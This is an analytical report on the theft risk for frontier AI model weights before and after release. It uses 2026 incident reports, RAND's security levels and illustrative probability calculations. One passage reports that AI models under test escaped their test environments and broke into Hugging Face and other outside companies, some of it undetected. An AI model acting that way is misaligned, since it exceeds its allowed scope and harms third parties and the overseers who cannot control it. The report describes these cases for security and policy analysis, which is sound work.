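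According to The Next Web, the people who used Mythos Preview without permission belonged to a private Discord channel devoted to gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models. They got in on 7 April with a contractor's help and by guessing the model's web address. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they based the guess on information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

Two outside companies therefore contributed to the breach, and Anthropic could not fully control the security of either. The Next Web calls the breach a vendor's security failure as much as Anthropic's. Anthropic still chose to rely on the vendor, and the model's address was predictable enough for amateurs to guess.

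The group had used the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg reported on it on 21 April. It still had access at that point and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access", which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, the group's members were building simple websites. This would look much like ordinary use and may have helped them stay hidden. A group that used Mythos to attack companies might have drawn attention sooner, or it might have done a lot of damage in the same two weeks.

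One member also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the group had some means of access besides the restricted release, because those models had no publicly known approved outside users. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's systems, which probably did not hold the weights.

### Two cases from autumn 2026

On 26 October 2026, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security startup founded by former DOGE members, had got into some of Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' business software. Anthropic said Cathedral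 had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success.

The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and staff messages. Some of the messages were about advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's report. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach model weights, its AI systems' code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

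The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral wrote that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger the most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Alex Stamos, a security executive whom the Post asked to review Cathedral's findings, thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

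The failed direct attack is probably better evidence about the safety of the weights than the successful indirect one, because a company can have insecure sales software and still guard its models well. But staff messages could help a more patient attacker work out which models exist, where they are and whom to bribe or deceive. When the Post's story appeared, Anthropic had at least one unreleased model, Mythos 5.2, an early version of which METR had examined in September.

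The other case involved an employee. On 30 September, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that US prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reported that the engineer had worked there since July 2025. It also noted that he is presumed innocent and that his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

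The recorder was probably planted on 28 September, the day Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found it two days later. The company therefore had at least one trained but unreleased model that its executives might have been discussing. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for.

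After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room. According to the FBI, the camera then filmed the engineer checking behind the television. Physical evidence like this is easier to find than a copied file. An engineer who used legitimate access to copy the weights might not have needed to plug in a device, and might have left no evidence to find.

| Incident | What outsiders could get | Stage of the model | Time before discovery | Weights taken? |
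|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Details of model design | Unclear | Unclear; public learned in July 2024 | No sign |
| xAI access leak, July 2025 | Use of at least 52 models | Internal use | Unclear | No sign |
| Mythos draft, March 2026 | Name and description | Internal use, 12 days before announcement | Unclear | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the running model | First day of restricted release | Apparently two weeks | No sign |
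| OpenAI recorder, September 2026 | Executives' conversations | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, other models in development | About two days | No sign, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic business systems, reported October 2026 | Staff messages and personnel data | No single model | Anthropic flagged part of it before Cathedral's report | No, according to Anthropic |

### Who wants unreleased models, and how quickly companies notice

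The Discord group said it was curious, Cathedral wanted to draw attention to weak security, and the engineer's motive is unknown. None is known to have tried to copy weights. The incidents are therefore good evidence that outsiders want to learn about and use unreleased models, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone tries to steal one.

Rival developers have a more obvious motive, though they can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The accusation does not concern stolen weights. It is slight evidence that the six companies had no stolen copies of those models, because a company with a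 copy of Claude on its own servers could produce as many answers as its chips allowed without Anthropic seeing the requests.

A rival that wants an unreleased model's abilities has to gain unauthorised access or steal the weights. Restricted release makes unauthorised access easier because it gives more people accounts they could share, sell or lose. David Lindner, the security chief who estimated that thousands of people had access to Mythos, said that the more people Anthropic let in, the more likely it was that an unauthorised person would gain access.

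AI developers have sometimes been slow to notice incidents caused by models they were running, or to tell the people affected. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible, according to a report relayed by James (2026) in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Just over a week after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said that AI systems it was testing had got into three outside companies earlier in the year. Nobody had detected this at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026).

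Detecting an insider can take much longer. According to US prosecutors, a Google engineer started copying confidential files about the company's AI computing centres in May 2022, and Google did not find out until around the end of 2023. These files were not model weights, which are much larger and which developers probably watch more closely. But the delay was longer than any documented wait between training and release. If a thief had copied a model's weights and gone unnoticed for as long, the developer would have released the model well before discovering the theft.

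### RAND's security levels

Whether a developer could stop a theft depends on who the thief is. RAND's 2024 study of weight security sorted attackers into five groups by skills and resources and defined a security level for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching group and any weaker one.

| Security level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop | Approximate size of their operation |
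|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

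The attacker budget that a developer must defend against rises tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. According to Delaney and Acharya, an SL5 developer would need measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons.

Most of the people involved in the 2026 incidents would belong in the first three rows of this table. The Discord group needed a contractor's help and a good guess. An engineer who used his job to steal the weights would count as an insider, and a developer should not expect to stop insiders until it reaches SL3. None of these incidents tested whether a developer could keep out a determined state.

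RAND's figures for people and time may also be out of date. AI agents can now do part of an attacker's work, as Cathedral's did at Anthropic. A team of ten with a strong hacking model might achieve what RAND expected of a much larger group in 2024. RAND defined its security levels by what an attacker can do, so the levels would still make sense, but more of the world's attackers would belong in the bottom rows. Developers can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, so the net effect on theft is unclear.

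### Where developers stand

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, reports that RAND judged developers' security insufficient in 2024 and thought even large investments might not stop the best-resourced attackers, such as states. The proposal calls for approval before training as well as before release, partly to protect against theft.

Developers have said little about which attackers they can resist, and some of their statements describe goals rather than existing protection. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, covered a class of models, called ASL-3, that could help people cause catastrophes. As quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), it required security strong enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could do so only at significant expense. By May 2025, when Anthropic first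 applied this standard to a model, its policy explicitly excluded protection against state programmes that target the company specifically. That puts its aim somewhere near RAND's SL3.

Google made a more modest claim. Delaney and Acharya noted that its model card for Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, described the model's security as "aligned with RAND SL2". Taken literally, this means Google expected to stop a lone professional with $10,000 but not necessarily a criminal gang. Google may have done better than that, since a company has little reason to promise more than it must. Delaney and Acharya thought it impossible to say exactly which level each developer had reached.

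Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, citing research indicating that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated and well-resourced attackers. These assessments are not fully independent, because *Certified Safe* and Delaney and Acharya both rely on RAND's study. Still, nobody in this literature argues that a developer can already keep out a major state that prioritises theft.

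Security has probably improved since the 2025 statements, for example through the measures OpenAI took while holding back GPT-6 Astra. Bengio and colleagues think coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly. But they write that securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years, and that companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. A few extra weeks before release are therefore enough to fix particular weaknesses, but far too few to get from SL3 to SL5.

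Delaney and Acharya doubt that developers would voluntarily pay for SL5, the highest security level. They consider it too expensive for any single company, and they point out that strict isolation slows research and puts off staff who are used to an open workplace. Competitors also get part of the benefit, for example when one company fixes a flaw in software they all use. A developer that improves its security might lose its lead to one that doesn't.

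### Protection before and after release

Few assessments compare the risk of theft before and after release. The most direct comparison is in a footnote to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). They write that stealing an internal model is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing the weights of a released one. They give this as a reason to largely exclude outside hackers from their guide, which focuses on insiders and misbehaving AI systems. They offer no evidence for this, so it is best read as informed opinion.

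Weights are large files, so a developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, but would need about 185 days at one megabit a second. At the slower rate, a thief caught after two weeks would have less than 8% of the file. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits on outgoing data. A tight limit is easier to maintain while only staff use the model, because a public model's servers have to send answers to millions of customers.

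Insider access complicates the comparison. During training, researchers need to work directly on the model, and some use versions without safeguards. Delaney and colleagues also note that internal AI models, and the staff who use them, often have access to model weights, security controls and the company's code. An attacker who took control of such a model or an employee's account would start much closer to the weights than a customer would. A careful developer could withdraw much of that access once training is over, but would have to do so again for the next model.

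The risk of theft may depend as much on how hard thieves try as on how difficult the weights are to steal. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country trying to overtake American developers would have to steal models before release, because stealing them afterwards would only let it follow behind. If this is right, a state might try hardest during the exposure window, even if the weights were somewhat better protected then. A criminal gang that wants any powerful model without safeguards has less reason to hurry. The monthly rate of theft by gangs could therefore rise at launch, while the rate of theft by states could fall.

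Nobody has published figures comparing how many people can reach a model's weights before and after its release, and developers have reasons not to. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account could help a malicious employee. The annex would include the number of staff with each level of access to the models. Regulators with several such reports could make the comparison.

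### Why the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the developer's service keeps running as usual. The developer can discover the theft only from traces of the copying or from what the thief does next.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because somebody posted the files online. A thief who did this with a frontier model would soon attract attention, and so might a gang that tried to sell the weights or demand a ransom. The absence of any such case is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and then publicised it. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one to study or run in secret. A state would have good reason to hide the theft, since its copy would be more valuable while the developer did not know about it.

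A rival company might also hide a theft by training the stolen model further, renaming it and releasing it as its own product. Outsiders might notice that it answered like the original, but they would have trouble proving theft, because a distilled model can resemble its source too. Resemblance becomes weaker evidence of theft as distillation becomes more common.

A developer that discovers a theft might not announce it. The news could drive away customers and investors, show other attackers where the defences are weak and embarrass the company in front of regulators. Investigators might also ask it to stay silent. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public even though it believed the hacker had no ties to a government. But developers do sometimes publish bad news. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had broken into other companies.

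The law requires only some disclosure. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows between 2 and 15 days for serious incidents, depending on severity. But SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers also cannot report thefts they have not noticed, and the officials who receive the reports need not publish them.

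If developers noticed half of all thefts and disclosed half of those, the public would hear about one theft in four. If two thefts had taken place, there would be a 56% chance that the public had heard about neither. The true shares noticed and disclosed are unknown, and they are probably much lower for thefts by states than for thefts by gangs. Even with perfect detection, a few years without a theft could rule out only fairly high theft rates.

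## Calculating whether longer testing raises the risk of theft

Whether longer testing makes things worse depends on the size of several effects. The argument against it is that each extra day before release gives thieves another day to steal a model that nobody can buy yet. But thieves can also steal the model after release, the developer can use the delay to improve its security, and testing may prevent harm that an earlier release would have caused.

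### The chance of theft during a wait

Let h be the theft rate per month and T the length of the wait in months, and suppose that h never changes. Split each month into n short intervals. The weights have a chance of 1 − h/n of getting through any one interval safely, and a chance of (1 − h/n)^(nT) of getting through the whole wait. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. The chance that somebody steals the weights during the wait is therefore:

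P = 1 − exp(−hT)

At an illustrative rate of 1% a month, the chance of theft is 1.98% over two months and 2.96% over three, so the extra month adds slightly less than a percentage point. Nobody knows the real rate, so the next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Theft rate per month (illustrative) | Two-month wait | Three-month wait | Added by the third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.10 points |
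| 1% | 1.98% | 2.96% | 0.98 points |
| 5% | 9.5% | 13.9% | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 18.1% | 25.9% | 7.8 points |

At the 1% rate, the added risk of theft depends more on when testing happens than on how long it lasts. Giving outside testers 20 business days just before release would add 0.90 percentage points, while testing mostly during post-training, with only a final week of checks, would add 0.23.

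### What zero known thefts can establish

The lack of any confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights puts only a loose upper limit on h. Suppose developers have held unreleased models for a total of 40 model-months, for example 20 models for two months each. This figure is illustrative because nobody has published a full list. At a constant rate h, the chance of no thefts in 40 model-months is exp(−40h). Setting this equal to 5% gives an h of about 0.075, or 7.5% a month. This is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the chance of no thefts would be below 5%. Dividing three by the number of model-months gives almost the same answer.

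A theft rate of 7.5% a month would be alarming, because it implies a 14% chance of theft over two months and 20% over three. But the record is also consistent with much lower rates. The chance of no thefts in 40 model-months is 67% at a rate of 1% and 96% at 0.1%, so this little data can hardly distinguish between those two rates. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 300 model-months without a theft.

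The bound also depends on how many thefts become public. If the public heard about only one theft in four, the 40 model-months would count as ten, and the bound would rise to 30% a month. It would also rise if one break-in could expose several models. If the 40 model-months came from companies that each had two unreleased models on the same servers, they would count as only 20 separate months, and the bound would double from 7.5% to 15%.

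A clean record from 2023 would also say little about 2026, because models have become more useful to thieves since then.

### Theft after release

A developer keeps the weights after release, so thieves keep their opportunity. To include it, take a fixed period of eight months from the end of training, which is roughly how long a stolen model might stay ahead of those anyone can download. If the theft rate is h₁ before release and h₂ afterwards, and the developer releases the model after T months, the chance of a theft in the whole period is:

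P = 1 − exp(−[h₁T + h₂(8 − T)])

Delaying release by a month means the weights spend that month at the pre-release rate of theft instead of the post-release rate. The delay therefore lowers the total chance of theft if release makes theft more likely, and raises it if release makes theft less likely.

| Monthly theft rates (illustrative) | Release after | Theft before release | Theft after release | Total over eight months |
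|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% before, 1.5% after | 2 months | 1.98% | 8.44% | 10.4% |
| 1% before, 1.5% after | 3 months | 2.96% | 7.01% | 10.0% |
| 1% throughout | 2 months | 1.98% | 5.71% | 7.7% |
| 1% throughout | 3 months | 2.96% | 4.73% | 7.7% |
| 1.5% before, 1% after | 2 months | 2.96% | 5.65% | 8.6% |
| 1.5% before, 1% after | 3 months | 4.40% | 4.66% | 9.1% |

With the first pair of rates, the longer wait makes a theft slightly less likely overall but raises the share of thefts that happen before release from 19% to 30%. With the rates reversed, the longer wait increases both the overall chance of a theft and the share that happen before release.

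This result depends on the fixed end date. If the model instead stayed worth stealing for six months after release, regardless of the release date, the longer wait would add a month of risk, and the total would rise from 10.4% to 11.3% with the first pair of rates. This could happen if open-weight developers had to wait for the release before they could distil the model and catch up.

Whether longer testing raises the risk of theft thus depends largely on whether release raises the theft rate. RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, a public service, and machines that another organisation runs for itself. The first three exist before release. Release usually adds the fourth and sometimes the fifth. RAND warns that thieves can still get the weights of an otherwise well-protected developer if less secure copies exist elsewhere.

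*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long outsiders take to get a capability that a developer is withholding, whether by theft, distillation, buying access through intermediaries or waiting for a rival's release. If these routes are independent and each has a constant rate, the total rate is the sum of the individual rates. The same holds for different ways of stealing the weights, so if release opens a new way, the total rate of theft can only rise unless release also closes or weakens an old one.

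The most disputed of the new routes is through cloud companies. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka noted that customers can use Claude in many regions and inferred that its weights were in a large number of Amazon and Google data centres and would soon be in Microsoft's. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights, and that unlimited physical access to the machines would make this fairly easy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that Anthropic applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere.

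Another commenter thought Habryka was confusing access to a building with access to data. Amazon designed its servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. Habryka answered that attackers have often defeated such protections once they had physical access to the hardware, and that one of Anthropic's own papers described safeguards most data centres still lacked.

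Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, or about 0.5% a month if spread evenly. That matches the illustrative rise from 1% to 1.5%, but only if every attempt succeeds and none of the risk exists before release. Both assumptions are too pessimistic, because an attempt could fail and a cloud company may already host the model during training. The estimate is also one person's guess, and an Anthropic employee in the discussion doubted that the companies had teams for stealing from partners.

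The rate could instead fall at release if many researchers lose their direct access to the weights when training ends. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people a developer can safely authorise to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Release could also reduce thieves' interest, because it closes part of the gap between a company's internal and public models. Delaney and colleagues expect that a wider gap would make the internal models more attractive to steal.

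The risk of theft seems somewhat more likely to rise than to fall at release, because thieves get more places to try. But none of this evidence comes from counting actual attempts.

### When the rate changes during the wait

A developer may be able to make a long wait safer than a short one. Suppose it could release a model after T₁ months with a theft rate of h₁, or take T₂ months and reduce the rate to h₂. The longer wait carries less risk of theft before release if:

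1 − exp(−h₂T₂) < 1 − exp(−h₁T₁)

Subtracting one from both sides, changing the signs and taking logarithms leaves a simple break-even condition:

h₂T₂ < h₁T₁

As an illustration, a model held for two months at a theft rate of 1% a month has a 1.98% chance of being stolen. Holding it for three months at 0.6% a month is safer, with a 1.78% chance. To justify the third month on theft risk alone, the developer would have to cut the monthly rate by more than a third, to below 0.67%. The longer the original wait, the smaller the cut needed for an extra month. Going from six months to seven requires a cut of about 14%.

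This version of the condition generously assumes that the lower rate applies from the first day. Security work takes time, so each month's risk has to be calculated separately and then added up. If the rate stays at 1% in the first month and then falls, it has to average less than 0.5% over the other two. If it falls only in the third month, the longer wait can't lower the total risk, because the first two months use up the whole allowance.

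Security improvements made late in testing can still lower the risk of theft after release. In the case with a rate of 1% a month before release and 1.5% after it, releasing after two months gives a 10.4% chance of theft over eight months. If the developer instead spends a third month before release on security measures that reduce the later rate to 1.2%, the chance is 8.6%. The measures are a reason to delay only if the developer would not have adopted them as early without the delay.

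Developers have sometimes made large changes to security shortly before a launch. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic decided to protect the model more strictly. The company described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. It is unknown whether such measures cut the theft rate by a third, but the two-person rule makes it harder for an employee acting alone to steal the weights.

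A few weeks of testing can also find security problems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Unlike testing whether a model refuses dangerous questions, this kind of testing could lower the theft rate if the developer fixed the weaknesses it found.

Anthropic's latest delay served both purposes. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a model's release because its misuse classifiers, which do not protect the weights, were not good enough. But Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. This limit leaves an attacker fewer accounts to take over and could lower the theft rate as soon as it takes effect.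 However, Anthropic has also brought outside evaluators into the company with "employee-like access" to its models, which works against that reduction.

The rate could also rise as the wait goes on. The constant-rate formula assumes that theft is as easy in the first week as in the tenth, although the most serious attackers may plan for months. Commey notes that the total time needed for a route with several sequential tasks generally does not follow the constant-rate pattern. If, for example, the rate is 0.2% in the first month, 1% in the second and 1.8% in the third, the chance of theft is 1.2% over two months and 3.0% over three. The third month adds almost 1.8 percentage points, nearly twice as much as it would at a steady 1%.

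How far this applies depends on when the attackers start. A group that begins planning when it hears about a new model would become more dangerous with each month, and a long wait gives the news more time to leak. A state that already has a spy or a hidden foothold at the company could try to steal the weights as soon as the model exists, so the risk from it may be highest in the first month.

### How much harm a theft does

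A theft before release is usually worse than one afterwards, because the thief gets a model that nobody else outside the company has. For Claude Mythos Preview, that lead could have lasted 105 days. Unfinished safeguards do not make an early theft worse, because a thief could also remove finished ones from a model stolen after launch.

Defenders' readiness matters more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software flaws in which a developer chooses how long to give defenders sole access to a new model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and write a working exploit. When both sides get the same model at the same time, attackers have the advantage because their route is shorter. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the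 simulated attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders were hardly better off.

In the simulation, giving defenders Mythos Preview first brought the frequency back down to 0.27. The best head start in the main calculation was 24 weeks, but this result depends heavily on the number of software flaws. It comes from a case with two flaws and falls by half with only one. Landolt and colleagues also had to estimate the models' abilities from the judgements of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Some evidence from outside the simulation also suggests that a head start helps. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

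The simulation leaves out theft by keeping attackers one model behind until the head start ends. At an illustrative theft rate of 1% a month, the chance that somebody would steal the weights and end a 168-day head start early is 5.4%. At 5% a month, it is 24%.

Commey provides a formula for the chance that a typical defender finishes its work before attackers get an equally useful model and before the public release:

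μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)T))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the rate at which attackers get the capability. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need almost five months on average. If theft at 1% a month is the attackers' only route, defenders have a 34% chance of finishing first within two months and a 46% chance within three. Removing the risk of theft altogether would raise these chances by less than one percentage point, so in this example defenders' slowness is a much bigger obstacle than theft.

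If the developer spends the extra month testing the model privately, defenders gain only from any flaws the developer reports to them. Testing during a restricted release gives thieves the same extra time, but it also lets defenders use the model.

The next table shows how the harm ratio affects the change in expected harm from theft when a developer releases a model after three months instead of two. Both cases cover the same eight-month period. A theft after release counts as 100 units of harm, and all figures are illustrative.

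| Harm of theft before release | 1% before, 1.5% after | 1% throughout | 1.5% before, 1% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the same) | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 300 (three times as much) | +1.5 | +2.0 | +3.3 |
| 1,000 (ten times as much) | +8.3 | +8.8 | +13.5 |

In the first column, the longer wait reduces the total chance of theft but still increases the expected harm if a theft before release is more than about 1.5 times as bad as one afterwards. So the simple argument against delay can still hold even if release raises the theft rate, which seems more likely than not. The table does not yet account for what the extra month of testing achieves.

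### The cost of running a stolen model

The harm of any theft also depends on how much the thief can do with the weights. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that stolen weights become relatively less valuable if developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power on each answer, because the thief still has to pay for that computing power.

Ord approximates the computing power that a model uses over its lifetime as:

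C ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens in each answer. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. On these figures, answering takes more compute than pretraining once the model has given ten billion answers.

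If each answer instead takes 100 times as many tokens because the model reasons at length, a company that gives ten billion answers would use about 100 times as much computing power on them as on pretraining. Stealing the weights would save it only about 1% of the total, leaving out post-training. But a hacking group might need only, for illustration, ten million answers. These would take a tenth of the computing power used for pretraining, so the theft would save the group most of the computing power it would otherwise need.

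Ord's argument therefore applies much more strongly to a rival that wants to serve millions of customers than to attackers with a few valuable targets. RAND concluded the opposite about the cost of misuse, describing the barrier as low once somebody has the weights, but it was considering the price of a small amount of text. Both can be right, because a research programme that uses trillions of tokens can be expensive even if each token is cheap.

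The argument also depends on where developers use the extra computing power. Ord imagines that the computing power used for training stays at about the level of GPT-4, while the amount used to produce answers grows a hundredfold. Developers can instead use long reasoning to produce training material for the next model, which then gives better answers with less reasoning. In that case, the weights contain the benefits of the extra computing power, and a thief gets those benefits without having to use that computing power. We can't tell from rising benchmark scores which of these is happening, because scores can rise through better weights or longer reasoning.

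High running costs reduce the harm from theft both before and after release, so they don't change which is worse. But they make theft less important relative to misuse by customers, who can rent the developer's chips along with its model, and this strengthens the case for longer testing. This argument is weakest for theft by states or large companies with plenty of their own chips, who also have the strongest reasons to want a model before its release.

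### The full comparison

The expected harm from releasing a model after T months is the sum of four parts:

E(T) = B(T) × L₁ + A(T) × L₂ + M(T) + W(T)

B and A are the chances of a theft before and after release, and L₁ and L₂ are the harm each would do. M is the harm from misuse and accidents once customers have the model. W is what people lose while they wait for it. Extending the wait from T₁ to T₂ reduces expected harm if:

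M(T₁) − M(T₂) > [B(T₂) − B(T₁)] × L₁ − [A(T₁) − A(T₂)] × L₂ + [W(T₂) − W(T₁)]

The left side is the misuse that the extra testing prevents. The right side is the extra harm from theft before release, minus the harm from the later thefts that the delay avoids, plus the cost of waiting.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a month before release and 1.5% a month after it, and that an early theft does 300 units of harm and a later one 100. Delaying release for the third month then adds 1.5 units of expected harm from theft. Suppose also that testing in that month has a 3% chance of leading the developer to fix a flaw that would otherwise cause 100 units of harm. The testing prevents 3 units of expected harm, so the delay is worthwhile if its other harms total less than 1.5 units. If the chance of fixing such a flaw were only 1%, the delay would do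 more harm than good even if it had no other harms.

METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms of this kind, such as criminals using a public model for cyberattacks. But the benefit of another month of testing depends on what testers would find and whether the developer would act on it. Extra time probably becomes less valuable as testing goes on, because a tester who has had only three days may find a serious flaw in the following week, while one who has run out of useful tests may find nothing.

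Besides losing sales, waiting keeps a useful model from customers and from defenders outside the restricted release. *Beware delaying public deployment* also warns that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand AI and react to it in time. This problem grows with the gap in ability as well as with the length of the delay.

| Part of the comparison | What the evidence shows | What is unknown |
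|---|---|---|
| Theft rate before release | No confirmed thefts, which allows rates of several percent a month | The rate itself, and how it changes during the wait |
| Theft rate after release | More servers, partners and possible routes | Whether this outweighs thieves' reduced interest |
| Harm of theft before release | The thief's lead can last weeks or months | What the thief would do with it |
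| Harm of theft after release | The thief still escapes the developer's controls | How much worse this is than ordinary misuse |
| Misuse that testing prevents | Tests have led developers to add safeguards and withhold models | How much harm one more week or month prevents |
| Cost of waiting | Customers and many defenders go without the model | Its size compared with the other parts |

The result is very sensitive to the unknown values. If both theft rates in the example were ten times lower, the third month would add only 0.15 units of harm from theft, and even a small chance of finding a serious flaw would justify the extra month. If the rates stayed at their original values but an early theft did 1,000 units of harm, the month would add 8.3 units, so testing would have to prevent more than fifty times as much harm as in the low-rate case.

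## Forecasts and proposals about the length of the wait

Many people who work on AI expect companies to keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, and perhaps never release them. The most discussed proposals of late 2026 would limit when a developer can use a new model for its own research. They would not make developers wait longer before release, and one would give companies a strong reason to release models sooner.

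### Whether the strongest models will stay internal

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether companies would release models that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier AI. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend, for example on the company's culture or on whether the government stepped in.

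The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competition, which came up in 12 interviews. Selling a model that speeds up AI research helps a company's rivals catch up. In ten interviews, participants pointed out that chips serving customers can't run the company's own research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. In six interviews, participants worried that outsiders would misuse a public model or copy its abilities through distillation.

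Participants who expected release mostly pointed to money. A startup founder said that AI companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and that investors want to see revenue. In seven interviews, participants thought the government might not allow developers to keep models secret, and one researcher at a leading company predicted that the FBI would raid a developer that tried. Others argued that customers in other fields have expertise that a developer lacks, and could find valuable uses for a model that the developer could not.

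In three interviews, participants doubted that a company could keep such a lead at all, because staff change jobs, rivals make the same discoveries and spies steal secrets. They mentioned theft to explain why secrecy would fail, rather than to argue for releasing models quickly.

These results are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Only seven worked at a leading AI company at the time, and four more had left one. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and nobody measured how often a second human reader would have interpreted the interviews the same way. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of the 25, for those who expected companies or governments to "increasingly"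 reserve such models for internal use. More people may have agreed with this prediction because it is weaker.

The most common prediction has so far been wrong under the study's broad definition. According to Liberty, AI agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human by mid-August 2026, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. But some participants may have been thinking of future models that could do research without people, and companies might treat those differently.

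One participant described a compromise in which a company keeps its largest model unreleased and sells cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would keep getting new products, but the large model's weights would remain exposed to theft indefinitely.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he points out that preparing a release slows a company's research. The company has to build classifiers and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and train the model in skills that customers want but AI researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel thinks a leading company will eventually expect to earn more by being first to reach superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) than by selling the models it already has. The participants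 who stressed revenue would presumably reply that a company needs sales to fund that effort.

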